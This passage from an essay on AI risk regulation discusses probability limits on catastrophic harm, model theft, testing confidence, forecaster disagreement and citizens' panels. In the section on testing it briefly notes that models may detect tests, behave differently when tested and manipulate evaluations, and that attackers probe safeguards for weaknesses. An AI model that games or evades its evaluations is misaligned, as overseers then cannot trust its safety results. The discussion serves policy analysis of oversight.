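4. They choose a measurable warning sign. Here it is a score of 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.
5. They work out how much protection a model with that score needs to stay within the limit. Here the answer is "security level 3" on a scale of how hard the model is to steal.
6. The developer keeps testing both the model and the protection. If the model reaches 60 per cent and security is below level 3, development stops until the developer fixes it.

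The limit, the model's capability and the protection depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. The arithmetic is simple if theft is the only way the model can cause damage:

P(damage) = P(theft) × P(damage if stolen)

The table uses invented figures for the second probability to show how much theft each limit would allow.

| Limit on damage per year | Chance of damage if stolen | Highest allowed chance of theft per year |
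|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 25% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.4% |

A panel that chose 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would make the developer cut the chance of theft tenfold. But a tenfold error by the experts would matter just as much. If the experts estimated that a stolen model had a 5 per cent chance of causing the damage and the true chance was 50 per cent, a developer that allowed a 20 per cent chance of theft would report a 1 per cent risk when the actual risk was 10 per cent. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that connecting a test score to a probability of harm remains difficult.

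Their examples also suggest why someone other than an engineer should review the limit. For harms that are hard to price, they propose describing a scenario and limiting its probability. Their sample limit is a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which would allow a 65 per cent chance of at least one such attack over ten years. The limit is only an illustration, but a panel shown both the one-year and ten-year probabilities might well reject it.

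### What testing can establish

Once a regulator has a limit, it needs evidence that a model meets it. As with reactor-years, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure, because 0.999999^3,000,000 is about 0.05. But an AI company can send a model that many requests automatically.

Some limits would take much less testing to confirm. A company could promise that attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Confirming this would take about 300 attempts, all unsuccessful. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable limit of this kind on its safeguards, though it is one of the few limits that could be checked directly.

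Even here, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble what will happen after release. Attackers search for a weakness rather than picking requests at random, and when they find one, they use it repeatedly and tell others. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will meet its own standard for misaligned AI, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI treats a model's performance in a single round of testing as a lower bound on its abilities, since users may later find ways to make it do more.

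Setting the limit per request is also a problem. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, a limit of one failure per million requests still allows 100 failures a day. Most would do little damage, but nobody can convert a limit on failures per request into a yearly chance of a catastrophe without estimating how many people will try to cause one and how many would succeed with the model's help.

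Nobody can test that last part by repetition, because a tester would need to release the model into three million separate worlds for a year and count the disasters. A regulator has to rely instead on a chain of estimates like the one for the stolen model. Safety engineers do the same for aircraft, but they can measure how often a pump or a sensor fails, while the estimates for AI also depend on the intentions of criminals and the behaviour of models that do not exist yet.

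### One limit, several verdicts

If nobody can measure the risk, the result depends on who estimates it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 figures, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and subject experts put it at 3 per cent. College graduates put it at either 2 per cent or one in 30 million, depending on the format of the question.

The table spreads each estimate evenly over the 78 years to 2100 and compares it with North Vancouver's two limits for landslides. Those limits apply to one person's risk of death. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability.

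| Source of the estimate | Risk per year | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 20,000 | Met | Broken |
| Subject experts | 1 in 2,600 | Broken | Broken |
| Graduates, answering in percentages | 1 in 3,900 | Broken | Broken |
| Graduates, answering "1 in X" | 1 in 2.3 billion | Met | Met |

A regulator enforcing the looser limit would allow AI development to continue based on the superforecasters' estimate but stop it based on the experts'. But if all the danger fell within a single decade, the superforecasters' estimate would be about one in 2,600 per year during that decade, which would exceed both limits.

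These estimates predate the release of ChatGPT, and the groups might give different answers now. They would still have to agree much more closely to settle the matter. If a limit falls within the eightfold gap between the two figures, the decision depends on which one is used. A panel could not know whether its limit fell in that gap without seeing the estimates first, but members who had seen them and wanted AI to go ahead could pick a limit just loose enough to allow it.

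A panel could instead say how a regulator should handle disagreement among experts. It might require that a model meet the limit according to the median expert's estimate, or according to nine experts in ten. Koessler and colleagues treat this as one of the value judgements behind any limit, since a cautious rule will block some safe models and a lenient one will allow some dangerous ones. Citizens may find it easier to weigh those two mistakes than to choose between limits of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

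### What citizens have contributed on AI

Public exercises on AI have tended to produce principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions online. Anthropic used the resulting "constitution", which set no limit on the probability of harm, to train an experimental model. The participants did not meet one another or question witnesses, so the exercise was closer to a survey whose respondents write the questions than to a citizens' jury.

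Citizens might agree on the principle that a chatbot should never help anyone make a weapon, but no developer can promise that a model will never do so. Someone still has to choose a number for how rare the failures must be before release, and at present the developer chooses it.

An organiser could put this question to a panel. Members could see what a failure looks like, hear how many legitimate scientists a stricter filter would turn away, and say how many successful attempts in 10,000 they would tolerate. Testers could then check a model against that limit, subject to the usual reservations about testing. This would resemble North Vancouver's task more than a question about extinction would, because members could weigh the drawbacks of a stricter limit against the protection it offered. Their answer would limit how often a safeguard fails, but analysts would still have to estimate what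 each failure could lead to.

### What a panel's number could do

The most obvious use for a panel's limit on catastrophe is a binding rule that forbids companies from releasing any model whose estimated risk exceeds it. With present estimates, such a rule would give much of the panel's power to whoever chose the forecasters. If the limit were one in 10,000 per year, an official could permit a model by consulting the superforecasters or forbid the same model by consulting the experts. A binding rule makes more sense for a narrower harm whose main causes engineers can test, such as the theft of a model or the failure of a filter.

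The number could instead set a burden of proof. The developer would have to show that the risk was below the limit, and any serious doubt would count against release. OpenAI and Anthropic already reason somewhat like this without a number. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument for safety. A panel's figure could set how strong that argument has to be.

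That helps only if developers can argue for one probability over another. A developer might persuade a regulator that a catastrophe is unlikely, but nobody has a method for showing that its yearly probability is one in 100,000 rather than one in 10,000. If developers had to prove that they met a very strict limit, it would therefore amount to a ban on the most capable models. Some panel members may want a ban, and others may only want developers to be careful, so the organiser would have to explain this consequence before the panel chose a limit.

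A third possibility is to use the number to trigger a review. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when an estimate exceeds the limit, the company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators. A regulator could act on the highest credible estimate without first deciding which forecasters are right, because a false alarm would delay the product and create some extra work but would not cancel it.

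The experts' estimate of the overall risk from AI, one in 2,600, already exceeds a limit of one in 10,000. A trigger based on overall risk would therefore send every new model to review, and the panel's number would make no difference. The regulator could instead apply the limit to the risk that each new model adds, but each company could then argue, as in the case of the five developers, that its own model adds almost nothing. To prevent this, the regulator would need to count similar models together.

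A review also needs someone with the power to refuse. Koessler and colleagues would let a regulator veto a release, or require developers to get the regulator's permission, when the estimate is over the limit. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and another company officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board must also approve when the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing. If a panel's number only led to another report for the same people, the company would still be deciding how much risk everyone else should accept.
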